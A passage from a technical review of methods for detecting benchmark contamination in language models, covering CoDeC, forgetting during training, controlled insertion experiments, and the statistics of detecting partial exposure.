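If the drop in confidence distinguished seen items from matched unseen ones as well as ReCaLL did, a seen dataset would score about four points higher than an unseen one of the same kind, for example 88% instead of 84%. In the CoDeC test, nearly all seen datasets scored above 80% and most unseen ones below 20%, so the gap was usually more than 60 points. The estimate is crude because CoDeC takes its context from the tested dataset and ReCaLL does not, but it suggests that memory of individual items explains only a small part of the gap.

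A blind baseline for CoDeC would measure how much one item helps to predict another without using the tested model. A compression program could do this by compressing each item alone, then after another item from the same dataset, and measuring how much the other item reduces the compressed size. The closest thing in the CoDeC paper is its measure of diversity.

### The OLMo training curve

The strongest evidence about what the score measures comes from an experiment on OLMo 7B. The Allen Institute for AI released snapshots of this model taken every 1,000 training steps, and Zawalski and colleagues used snapshots from different points in training to score seen and unseen datasets.

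Before training, all scores were near 50%, because context changes an untrained model's confidence at random. Within the first 500 to 1,000 steps, the scores fell towards zero, as the model became able to use context and almost any example helped. The main exception was a dataset of code, whose score fell only to 33%. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the scores of the training datasets rose sharply, while those of the unseen datasets settled near their final values. Little changed from then until step 477,000.

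Step 10,000 is about 2% of the way through training. If the model reads shuffled data once, it has by then read only about 2% of the items that count as "seen". CoDeC pairs each item with a context example, and the chance that the model has read both is about 0.04%. If only such pairs produced high scores, the scores should have been near the level of unseen data at this step and risen gradually throughout training. Instead, they were already almost at their final values, so the high scores at that stage must have come from familiarity with the kind of text.

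This argument depends on how the training run used its data. According to Groeneveld and colleagues, the OLMo team cut the documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens and shuffled them, so no source came first. Each step processed about 4.2 million tokens, so 10,000 steps cover 42 billion tokens and 477,000 steps cover 2.0 trillion, one pass through the training sample. The Allen Institute released two main versions of OLMo 7B, trained on 2 and 2.5 trillion tokens, and 477,000 steps matches the first. In the 2.5-trillion-token run, *CheckMIABench* puts the end of the first pass at step 452,000, so step 477,000 would be slightly into a second pass. In either run, the first 10,000 steps cover about 2% of the data.

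The argument also requires that the test items were not concentrated in the early batches. The CoDeC paper describes them as random samples, and the shuffling would spread even items from a single file of the corpus over the whole training run.

Duplicates are a more serious complication, since the model may have been trained on another copy of an item early on. But a text would need about 33 copies in the corpus to have an even chance of appearing in the first 2.1% of the data, and about 108 copies for a 90% chance. Some licence notices and standard phrases may be that common, but ordinary web pages and articles rarely are, particularly since Dolma was deduplicated.

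Memory of individual items may gradually replace general familiarity during training without changing the score, in which case the score could not distinguish the two. A direct test would take the snapshot at step 10,000 and compare items already used in training with items from the same sources that had not been used. The published data order makes this test possible, but the CoDeC paper does not include it.

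### Familiarity as a form of contamination

Zawalski and colleagues interpret the curve similarly. They write that by step 10,000 the model has seen enough to recognize and memorize the *distributions* of its training sets, and they do not regard this as a flaw. They define contamination to include training on a dataset "or similar data", and they do not treat a high score as proof of membership.

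This reply is consistent, but it changes what the AUC experiment can support. The experiment's labels are based on whether a dataset was in the training corpus, while the score is supposed to measure something broader. Under the broader definition, held-out Wikipedia text is contaminated for a model trained on Wikipedia, and a new set of exam questions is contaminated for a model trained on many other sets.

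The team also argues that the score still distinguishes exposure from mere familiarity, because training data score near 100% and related but unseen data score noticeably lower. The related data were news, product reviews and an old book, which differ from the training data in source or date. The OLMo curve provides a closer comparison, because the items the model had not yet read came from the same sources as those it had. These unread items already scored nearly as high as they would at the end of training.

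Zawalski and colleagues conclude from the early rise that CoDeC can catch benchmark leaks soon after training begins, but the datasets behind that rise were very large. Wikipedia, the smallest source in Dolma, has 3.7 billion tokens, and OLMo would have trained on roughly 58 million of them by step 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each has 100,000 tokens. None of the seen datasets in the main test was a benchmark of that size, so the 99.9% does not show how often CoDeC would miss one that a model had trained on once among trillions of other tokens.

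## Testing CoDeC by training models on a benchmark on purpose

The seen and unseen datasets in the tests on public corpora differed in much more than exposure. Deliberate training avoids this problem because the tester scores the same dataset before and after training the model on it. The items, their format and their diversity stay the same, so only the training can explain a change in the score. Zhang and colleagues validated PaCoST in a similar way, by fine-tuning models on part of WMDP.

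### Fine-tuning on ten datasets

Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 on ten datasets, one at a time. Five came from the Pile: Hacker News, Wikipedia, GitHub, arXiv and a sample of the whole corpus. The other five were GSM8K, news articles, Amazon reviews, *Colonial Memories* and the web article on the war in Ukraine. In each case the CoDeC score rose above 90%.

The second group is more informative, because Pythia and GPT-Neo had already trained on the Pile, and most parts of it had high scores before any fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the only benchmark among the ten datasets, Pythia's score started below 20%, and two passes of fine-tuning raised the 410-million-parameter version's score to 100%.

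The experiment works for Qwen3 even though its developer has not published the training data, because the experiment itself trains the model on the chosen dataset. If Qwen3 had already trained on that dataset, its score would have started high and had less room to rise, making the effect look smaller. The result shows that CoDeC responds to exposure in a recent model, but not which datasets Qwen3 had been trained on before the experiment.

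Fine-tuning could also raise the score by damaging a model's general ability to use context, as apparently happened with GPT-OSS 20B. A tester can rule this out by training the model on one dataset and computing the score on a different one.

### Questions the model never trained on

To test CoDeC, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on MMLU questions. The model's score on Project Gutenberg books did not rise, so the training had not made all context useless. Its scores on other question-answering benchmarks rose slightly but stayed far below the range that counts as contamination. The researchers attribute this rise to the format, style and structure these benchmarks share with MMLU. The pattern was almost the same when they trained on the other datasets and scored MMLU.

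CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions held out of training and to shortened questions. Conversely, training on fragments or otherwise altered versions of the questions raised the score on the complete originals. In another test, a GPT model rephrased benchmark items while keeping their meaning. Training on one version and scoring the other still gave a clear sign of contamination.

When the effect of training on one wording of a question carries over to other wordings, it weakens tests such as PaCoST, which compare originals with paraphrases, but it raises a CoDeC score. Zawalski and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the training data cannot keep CoDeC from detecting contamination.

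Because of the same carry-over, a tester cannot tell which questions the model was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and both halves then score 95%. Training on the other half would have produced equally high scores.

### Mixing the benchmark with other text

A model trained only on grade-school math for hundreds of steps may start to predict math problems in any context. Zawalski and colleagues therefore mixed a benchmark with several parts of the Pile to imitate an ordinary training corpus. In another run, they combined several unseen datasets and tracked each one's score. Contamination was clearly visible in both runs, so the effect does not require training on a single dataset.

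These runs still differ from pretraining because the benchmark comes at the very end of training and makes up a much larger share of the text than it would on the web. For comparison, 10,000 benchmark questions amount to about half a million tokens. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, calculate that this is 0.003% of a corpus of 15.5 billion tokens, which is itself small by current standards.

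### How later training erases exposure

Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on web text that contained questions from seven benchmarks. They repeated some questions up to 144 times and left out 10,000 others. Because both groups came from the same mixture of benchmarks, the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of training on the questions.

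Training length is given in multiples of the Chinchilla amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At one Chinchilla, a model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49.2% of the questions that were not in its training data, 64.8% of those that appeared four times and 96.1% of those that appeared 144 times. Longer training reduced this gain in accuracy. With twelve copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 percentage points at two Chinchilla and no measurable amount at fifteen.

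To test for forgetting, they included benchmark questions in the smallest model's training data only between the first and second Chinchilla, then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla, about 12.5 billion tokens, the model was no more accurate on the exposed questions than on the unseen ones, even those repeated 144 times. The difference in loss also shrank, which matters for CoDeC because loss is confidence with the sign reversed. When the later training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the difference stopped shrinking before it reached zero, so new text is evidently important for forgetting.

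The effect of contamination also faded in a larger model. The team added four copies of each question from four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then trained it on ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training, which removed 87% of the gain. About two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA (a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning), and no significant gain remained on WinoGrande or the easy ARC questions.

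Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update from step t₁ that directly remains at step t₂ is

w = (1 − γ₍t₁₊₁₎λ) · … · (1 − γ₍t₂₎λ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the update by 0.99997, so about 5% of it is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that actual forgetting was faster. They calculate that, by the end of training, the direct contribution of the first 40% of training has vanished for OLMo 7B, and that of the first 10% for Llama 3 405B. They treat this as a rough guide because early data also influence a model indirectly, by changing the course of its later training.

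The effect of repeating questions throughout training is harder to erase. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with the benchmark questions spread evenly over the run. Four copies of the questions raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Some copies came late in training, and the earlier experiments had also found the strongest effect when questions were spread out rather than bunched together.

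The CoDeC experiments did not include long clean training after the fine-tuning, so they do not show whether a score above 90% would last. The part of the score that comes from memory of particular items would probably fade along with the difference in loss. Familiarity with the kind of text might last longer if the model continues to train on similar material. A model could therefore have trained on a test set early and still get a low score. That score would be a false negative about the training data, although the early exposure might no longer raise the model's accuracy on the benchmark.

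### Test items inserted at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built models for studying exposure during pretraining. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each comes in a standard version and a "perturbed" version, whose training text also contains book passages, invented biographies and benchmark items, including questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA. The team decided at random whether to insert each item and how often, up to 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts. Together, the insertions make up 0.016% of the larger corpus.

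Random assignment makes the items with zero insertions a matched clean reference. On the 8-billion-parameter model with 500 billion training tokens, the item-level AUCs for MMLU were:

| Times inserted | Average loss | Min-K%++ | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 58.0% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 62.8% | 73.1% | 59.3% |
| 16 | 85.7% | 94.3% | 77.5% |
| 64 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

A single insertion is hardly detectable from one question, but pooling many questions can reveal it. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUC of 52.9% means that the average scores of seen and unseen questions differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 questions of each kind, that gives a t-value of about 2.3, which is statistically significant. Given matched unseen questions, a tester could therefore detect a whole benchmark that appeared only once among 500 billion training tokens.

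CoDeC has no such reference, and the change in its score might be small. If a drop in confidence distinguished seen from unseen questions as well as the average loss did, one insertion would add about 6 points to the score, based on the formula for the AUC of a yes-or-no signal. If it worked as well as Min-K%++, one insertion would add about 16 points. MMLU's CoDeC score was 37% on a model that had not seen it, so one insertion might raise the score to between 43% and 53%, well short of 80%, and four might raise it to between 63% and 83%. These rough estimates cover only memory of individual questions, and scoring the Hubble models with CoDeC would replace them with measurements.

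The trace would probably be weaker in a model trained on trillions of tokens, such as Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion. Wei and colleagues found less memorization when text was inserted the same number of times into 500 billion tokens of training data than into 100 billion. Larger models partly offset this, because they memorize text after fewer repetitions.

Memorization also depends on when the model sees a text. When the team inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. When it inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than it did with evenly spread insertions. Fine-tuning therefore resembles late exposure, which leaves the strongest trace. It is a reasonable approximation of adding benchmark data late in training, as happened with GSM8K's training split in OLMo 2, but a poor approximation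 of seeing a question once on a web page early in training.

The Hubble models also show that training on part of a benchmark need not improve accuracy on the rest. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single insertion raised accuracy on the inserted items of some benchmarks. Accuracy on items that were never inserted mostly stayed the same, apart from small gains on PopQA (a set of factual questions) and in some HellaSwag settings. It fell on WinoGrande, where a model that has memorized one sentence of a pair tends to get the other wrong. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions also failed to answer the originals.

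These results differ from those of Spiesberger and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on half of MuSR raised accuracy as much on the other half as on the half used for training. Differences in the amount and concentration of training probably explain much of this.

### Exposure in another language

A benchmark can also enter the training data in translation. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus none, 10%, 50% or all of the MMLU test questions in Arabic. They then gave the models the original English test. For all four models, accuracy rose with each increase in the share of test questions included in Arabic.

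They also applied two detectors to the English text. TS-Guessing shuffles the answer options, hides the text of a wrong one and asks the model to fill it in. If the model instead reproduces the position that the option had before the shuffle, this counts as a sign of memorization. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The second detector was Min-K%++. The last two columns give the results after training on all the Arabic questions:

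| Model | English accuracy, no Arabic | English accuracy, all Arabic | TS-Guessing | Min-K%++ AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% | 1.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% | 20.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% | 4.4% | 38.5% |

TS-Guessing gave a strong signal only for Llama, and Min-K%++ never exceeded 50% on MMLU. Neither detector showed any sign of exposure for Mistral, which gained the most accuracy.

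Some of the rise in accuracy may come from extra training in general. Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic questions to a fixed set of English ones, so the models that saw more of the Arabic questions also had more training. Gemma began below the 25% expected from guessing and may partly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training the control models on an equal number of unrelated Arabic questions would show how much of the rise came from exposure to the benchmark itself. The effect was also inconsistent on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, where Mistral's score fell from 30.2 to 11.4.

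Abbas and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers in English, Arabic and French, on the idea that exposure makes them agree more often. Agreement did rise, from 27.4% to 85.1% for Gemma. But Gemma answered only 28.4% of the English questions correctly, so most of this agreement was probably on wrong answers. A preference for one answer position could also raise agreement, and the team does not present agreement as proof of exposure.

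They did not test CoDeC. This set-up would be a difficult test for it, because even the control models had trained on English multiple-choice questions. If those questions were similar enough to the test questions, the control models might already score high, so the Arabic questions could raise the score only a little. A better experiment would use models without this English training and compare the effects of translated MMLU questions and unrelated Arabic ones.

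### Whether exposure changed the benchmark score

A detector can miss exposure that may have raised accuracy, as in the Arabic experiment, and exposure can occur without a lasting gain, as in the experiments on forgetting. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) therefore separates whether a model saw a benchmark from how much this changed its score. To measure the change in score directly, Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks that no model could solve reliably without a private piece of information.

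Each task shows a code and four possible values, for example four thresholds for filtering a table. A private list determines which value belongs to the code, and nothing in the task reveals the match. The model chooses a value, a fixed program inserts it into a database query or a Python function, and the result counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. Before the experiment, Singh ran all four options for each task to confirm that exactly one passed.

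Singh then fine-tuned two copies of each model, using adapters (small sets of additional parameters). One copy learned the answers to half of the tasks and the other copy learned the rest. Every task therefore has an exposed and an unexposed result, and differences in difficulty cancel. Each copy saw every answer 32 times in each of two formats. Accuracy on the original wording was:

| Model | Tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Difference |
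|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 |

All four differences are statistically significant. They barely changed when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained when Singh renamed the tables or data fields. Exposure raised accuracy in every case, but the models still chose wrongly most of the time on tasks whose answers they had seen 64 times.

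The size of these effects does not carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Singh chose the strength of the adapters and the randomness of the models' answers, both of which can change the result, and trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks. The correct answers to the tasks were also arbitrary, whereas a model may be able to work out the answer to an ordinary question without having seen it.

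Training on half of the tasks exposed each copy to their format, but its accuracy on the unexposed half stayed at the 25% expected from guessing. The transfer experiments with MMLU suggest that CoDeC might still give both halves a high score. If so, the high score on the unexposed half would not mean that the model's accuracy there was inflated.

Estimating the inflation for an ordinary benchmark requires knowing how often some of its items appeared in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) simulates this with the Hubble models, using about 4,000 test items with known numbers of insertions to calibrate a correction for the rest. It compares these models with the standard models, which were trained the same way without the insertions. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions of a model sometimes give different answers to questions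 that were in neither one's training data.

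## Detecting a benchmark of which only a part was seen

Most dataset-level tests compare a model that trained on a whole dataset with one that trained on none of it, but a model trained on web text has often seen only part of a dataset. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large text collections, flagged at most 44 of 1,000 items from SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) in the Pile and about 400 in DCLM-baseline, a public corpus of filtered web pages.

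Partial exposure is harder to detect. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) fine-tuned models on random parts of several instruction datasets and then tried to detect this. When the models had trained on 75% of a dataset, the detector missed one model on each of two datasets. At 50%, it missed some models on every dataset, including three out of ten models on two of the datasets.

When a detector finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may have been too weak. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) try to separate these cases by calculating in advance how much of a benchmark a model must have seen for a test to detect it.

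### The exposed fraction and the efficacy of a score

The exposed fraction, α, is the share of a benchmark's items that were in the training data. Suppose a detector gives every item a score, such as its average loss. Scores of clean items follow one distribution, P₀, and scores of seen items follow another, P₁. The scores of a partly exposed benchmark are then a mixture:

Q = (1 − α) · P₀ + α · P₁.

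The equation assumes that training on some items does not change the model's behaviour on the others, so with α = 10%, the model behaves on nine out of ten items as a clean model would.

The exposed fraction alone does not determine whether a test can succeed. If training on an item leaves no trace in its score, even full exposure is undetectable. Shihab and colleagues measure the strength of the trace by the score's efficacy:

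e = |mean score of seen items − mean score of clean items| / standard deviation of clean items.

If clean items have an average loss of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and seen items average 1.7, the efficacy is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If both groups' scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, this corresponds to an item-level AUC of about 64%.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose 10% of the items in this example are exposed. The benchmark's average loss then falls by only a tenth of 0.3, or 0.03, which is α · e = 0.05 standard deviations. Meanwhile, chance typically moves the average of m items by 1/√m standard deviations. Dividing the shift by the noise gives

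α · e · √m,

so a test can make up for a small exposed fraction or a weak score with more items, but only slowly. Halving the exposed fraction quadruples the number of items needed.

For a false-positive rate of 5%, the average must move by 1.645 times the noise before the test reports contamination. To cross that threshold 80% of the time, the expected shift must be larger again by about 0.84. The two add up to about 2.486, which gives

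m = (2.486 / (α · e))².

With e = 0.5 and α = 10%, the test needs about 2,470 items. GSM8K's test split has 1,319, which is enough to detect exposure only when α is at least about 14%.

This calculation assumes that the tester knows the average score of clean items exactly. In practice, the tester estimates it from n clean reference items, so m in the formula becomes m · n / (m + n). With a reference set as large as the GSM8K test split, the smallest detectable fraction rises from 14% to 19%. With 250 reference items and an efficacy of 0.5, it stays above 31% no matter how large the benchmark is.

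Realistic efficacies can be much lower than 0.5. The item-level AUCs for MMLU that Wei and colleagues measured on their largest Hubble model can be converted into approximate efficacies, again for bell-shaped scores with equal spread. For a benchmark of 1,319 items and a known clean average, the formula then gives these limits:

| Times each exposed item was inserted | Efficacy, average loss | Smallest detectable fraction | Efficacy, Min-K%++ | Smallest detectable fraction |
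|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 67% | 0.29 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 15% | 0.87 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.51 | 5% | 2.23 | 3% |

A better score helps, but only up to a point. Shihab and colleagues prove a limit for every possible test that uses the same measurements. It depends on ρ, which measures how much the whole distributions of seen and clean measurements differ, not just their averages. No score's efficacy can exceed ρ. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the power of any test is at most

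5% + ½ · √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

The limit is about 24% with ρ = 0.5, 1,319 items and 2% exposure. A tester could exceed it only with more items or with measurements that carry more information about exposure.

### Where the sample-size formula fails

Shihab and colleagues checked the formula on 12 pairings of a small model with a text source. For each pairing, they split 1,400 Wikipedia or news texts at random and continued training the model on one half, with four copies of each text. They assembled artificial benchmarks in which the model had seen 20% of the texts. Nine pairings passed their check that a classifier using only the texts could not tell the halves apart.

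The formula gave too few items in all nine pairings. Its sample sizes ranged from 14 to 72, and the test's actual power with them was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. For the eight pairings where the researchers could estimate how many items were needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number.

Poor estimates of efficacy do not explain most of these failures. In an earlier round, one model's efficacy was 4.62 on the items used for planning and 4.31 on new ones. Even with the lower figure, the formula predicted 77% power, but the test achieved only 56%. The likelier cause is that the formula treats averages as bell-shaped, which is a poor approximation for small samples. A set of 14 texts with 20% exposure includes only about three seen texts, so the result depends heavily on which three they are. The formula also ignores the spread of scores among seen items. In addition, the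 test was somewhat conservative, producing fewer false positives than the permitted 5%. Shihab and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed.

To solve this, they simulate the test. They take items known to be clean or seen, draw many artificial benchmarks of a given size from them, run the actual test on each and count how often it detects the exposure. They increase the size until the test succeeds often enough, with a safety margin, and confirm the result on items they had set aside. For eight of the nine pairings, this gave a benchmark size of 30 to 120 items and a power of 79% to 92%.

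In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80%, so it gave no sample size. The formula had given 22 items, but the test detected almost nothing with them. The chosen score had an efficacy of 2.77 on the planning items but did not work on the others, so a high efficacy in one sample does not guarantee that a score will work on other items. The simulation can also be too cautious. In a pilot, it gave no sample size for a pairing in which the test achieved 99% power with the formula's 190 items.

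The formula may be more accurate for larger samples. In three training runs with SQuAD items, it predicted that the test would need 371, 208 and 301 items to detect 20% exposure with 80% power. The test reached that power between 256 and 512 items in the first and third runs and between 128 and 256 in the second, consistent with all three predictions. The 2,470 items in the earlier example are therefore a plausible minimum, though none of these experiments tested the formula at that size.

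Both the formula and the simulation require items that the model is known to have seen and matching clean items. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has neither. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* proposes that developers create them by deliberately inserting some test items into the training data. In its simulations on the Hubble models, ten inserted items were enough to convert a simple detector's scores into reasonable probabilities of exposure, and inserted Wikipedia passages often worked as well as benchmark items.

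### Injecting SQuAD items in four forms

How well a detector works also depends on the form in which the model saw the benchmark items. To measure this, Shihab and colleagues continued training Pythia-160M for 400 steps on text from the Pile mixed with four copies each of 200 SQuAD items. They kept another 200 SQuAD items out of training. In separate runs, the 200 training items appeared verbatim, as paraphrases, with their words shuffled, or as answers only.

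Each run had a clean twin, which started from the same model and used the same background text, order and number of steps, but no injected items. The researchers measured the gap in average loss between exposed and held-out items in the contaminated model, then subtracted the same gap in its twin. They repeated this with five random seeds. The effects below are in standard deviations of the clean scores, so they can stand in for e in the formula:

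| Form of exposure | Effect (mean ± standard deviation over seeds) | Items needed to detect 10% exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 1.01 ± 0.07 | about 610 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 ± 0.09 | about 1,260 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 ± 0.04 | about 3,190 |
| Answers only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | no measurable effect |

The first three effects were clearly above zero and in the same order in every seed, but five seeds are too few to make the differences between them significant after correction for three comparisons. The model also saw fewer items as paraphrases than in the other forms, because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed an automatic check that they kept the meaning and the answer.

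Without the twins, answer-only exposure would have appeared to work. Its efficacy was 0.19 when measured on the contaminated models alone, but the twins, which had trained on neither group of items, had about the same gap between the two groups. Shihab and colleagues call this baseline drift. Such a gap can arise by chance, because the averages of two random groups of 200 items typically differ by about 0.1 standard deviations. Efficacy ignores the direction of the difference, so a chance gap always looks like a positive signal. Continued training on the background text can also affect the two groups slightly differently. Subtracting the twin's gap removes both effects.

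Comparing the twins also makes it less important whether the Pile, on which Pythia was trained, already contained some SQuAD items. Any earlier exposure is the same in both models, so the difference between them measures only the effect of the added training.

The answer-only result does not show that training on answers is always undetectable. SQuAD answers are short phrases from a passage, such as a name or a date, which reveal little about the question on their own. In the fine-tuning that PaCoST detected, the model learned each answer with the question in view. The experiment also used only one small model. A true effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation would have been hidden by the variation between seeds.

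### How partial exposure changes a CoDeC score

Shihab and colleagues did not test CoDeC, and they listed ReCaLL in their protocol but did not run it. Their mixture equation can still illustrate what partial exposure might do to a CoDeC score. Suppose, with invented rates, that context lowers the model's confidence in 20% of a benchmark's clean items and 95% of its seen items. The expected score is then 20% + 75% · α:

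| Exposed fraction | Expected CoDeC score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 10% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 38.8% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% |

When 10% of the items are exposed, the score is 27.5%, which is lower than the score of a completely clean model with a base rate of 30%. Even when half the items are exposed, the score stays below 60%, a range that Zawalski and colleagues interpret as no evidence of contamination. It reaches their threshold for strong evidence only when 80% of the items are exposed.

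With 1,000 items, an auditor who knew that the clean rate was 20% could easily detect a rise to 27.5%. But clean rates vary widely between datasets and can also differ between models.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to estimate the exposed fraction. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an estimator that, rearranged, is

α = (suspect mean − clean mean) / (seen mean − clean mean).

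In the example, this is (27.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 10%. If the auditor wrongly assumes a clean rate of 25%, the estimate falls to about 4%, and if they assume 15%, it rises to about 16%. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) also treats the exposed fraction as an unknown proportion in a mixture and reports accurate estimates, but for image generators, not language models.

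A usable score should at least rise steadily with the share of texts the model has seen. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025) tests this by varying that share from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. On BookMIA, a test set of book passages, the scores of several older detectors tended to fall as the share rose. The paper's own detector, the Kernel Divergence Score, rose steadily on WIKIMIA, but WIKIMIA's seen and unseen texts also differ in topic and date, which may partly explain the rise.

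CoDeC probably does not follow the simple mixture exactly. It draws its context from the same benchmark, so at 10% exposure a seen item usually follows an unseen one. The invented rate of 95% is for a benchmark in which both the item and its context were seen, and the rate might be lower when only the item was.

Training on some items may also raise the CoDeC score of the remaining items, as it did with MMLU. If this effect raised the rate for unexposed items in the example from 20% to 60%, a benchmark with 10% exposure would score 63.5%. The exposure would be easier to notice, but the estimator above would put the exposed fraction at 58%. Held-out items from the same benchmark would no longer be a good reference, because they would score 60%, only 3.5 points below the suspect benchmark.

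It is unclear how common such spillover is. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark. But in the Hubble models, memorizing some test items mostly did not improve accuracy on the others. Shihab and colleagues check for spillover by comparing scores on clean items before and after contamination, but this comparison can reveal only large changes.

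### Reading a report of "no contamination found"

In the PaCoST paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a p-value of 0.05 or more as a lack of significant evidence of contamination, but their written algorithm returns "not Contaminated" in the same case. The p-values from their own fine-tuning experiment imply efficacies of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for fully exposed questions. They screened public models with 400 questions per benchmark. At the highest of these efficacies, a test of that size would reach 80% power only if the model had seen about 40% or more of the questions. At the lowest, it would not reach 80% power even if the model had seen them all. Their 36 non-significant results are therefore compatible with substantial partial exposure.

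Testers who report a negative result should give the smallest exposed fraction that the test could probably have detected, and the form of exposure. In the GSM8K example, that would be 14% verbatim exposure at an efficacy of 0.5, provided the clean average is known. The test would still miss a fifth of benchmarks with that much exposure, and one in twenty with about 18%. Testers should also report how they estimated the efficacy and whether the suspect items could be distinguished from the clean reference by their text alone.

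Such a statement is still not a guarantee. Shihab and colleagues derive a lower bound on the exposed fraction that requires far fewer assumptions, but the bound was zero in all their experiments, including those with known exposure. Given the differences they measured between seen and clean items, certifying 10% exposure would take at least 14,000 suspect items and as many clean ones. They planned to check whether efficacy could predict the failures in the 25-model audit by Zarzecki and colleagues, but have not yet done so.

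Exposure too small to detect can still matter for a model's score. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's items are exposed at random and the model would have answered 60% of those correctly anyway. If exposure helps only on the exposed items, it can add at most four percentage points to the model's accuracy. If the model would otherwise have got all the exposed items wrong, the gain can reach ten points, enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

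## An independent test of detectors on benchmark splits with known exposure

Nearly all the tests of CoDeC described so far come from the team that developed it. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues published an independent audit of CoDeC and two rival detectors. It covers 25 models whose exposure to the benchmark splits they considered known. The detectors made 335 decisions about whether a model had trained on a given split, and 201 were correct.

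Most of the audit compares two splits of the same dataset, only one of which was in the training data. An auditor often needs to tell such splits apart, because the score is invalid only if the model was trained on the test split.

### Dataset Inference with real or generated reference text

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, had in mind an author who suspects that a company trained a model on their books. The author supplies the published text and some unpublished text of the same kind, such as drafts. The test then has four steps:

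1. Divide the suspect texts and the unseen texts at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute many detection scores for each text, such as average loss, Min-K% and zlib. The audit used 52.
3. On half A, fit a linear model that predicts from these scores whether a text belongs to the suspect set or the unseen set.
4. Apply the linear model to half B and use a one-sided t-test to check whether it still tells the two sets apart. A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence of exposure.

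The method combines many scores because no single one worked on every kind of text. The AUC of Min-K%, for example, varied between about 40% and 70% on random subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the combined test gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of the Pile that Maini and colleagues tried. When they compared two sets of unseen text, the p-values were always above 0.5. A perfectly calibrated test would give values below 0.5 half the time, so the combined test seems cautious.

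The linear model learns any difference between the two sets, so the test is invalid if the sets differ in anything but exposure. Maini and colleagues demonstrated this danger by using Min-K% to compare held-out Wikipedia text from the Pile with newer Wikipedia articles. Pythia had trained on neither, but Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of about 70%.

Many auditors have no unseen text that matches the suspect documents, so Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), generates it. The method cuts the suspect documents into snippets and fine-tunes a small language model on some of them. The model then generates new endings for the other snippets from their beginnings. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated ones as the unseen set.

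Generated text may be recognizable as such, so the method trains two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the detection scores from the model under test. If the scores make the second classifier significantly better than the first, the method reports exposure.

### Seen and held-out text from the Pile

Zarzecki and colleagues first tested four sizes of Pythia on text from four parts of the Pile: web pages, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News and Stack Exchange. For each part, they used both training text and held-out text. This gave 32 decisions per detector, half of them about training text.

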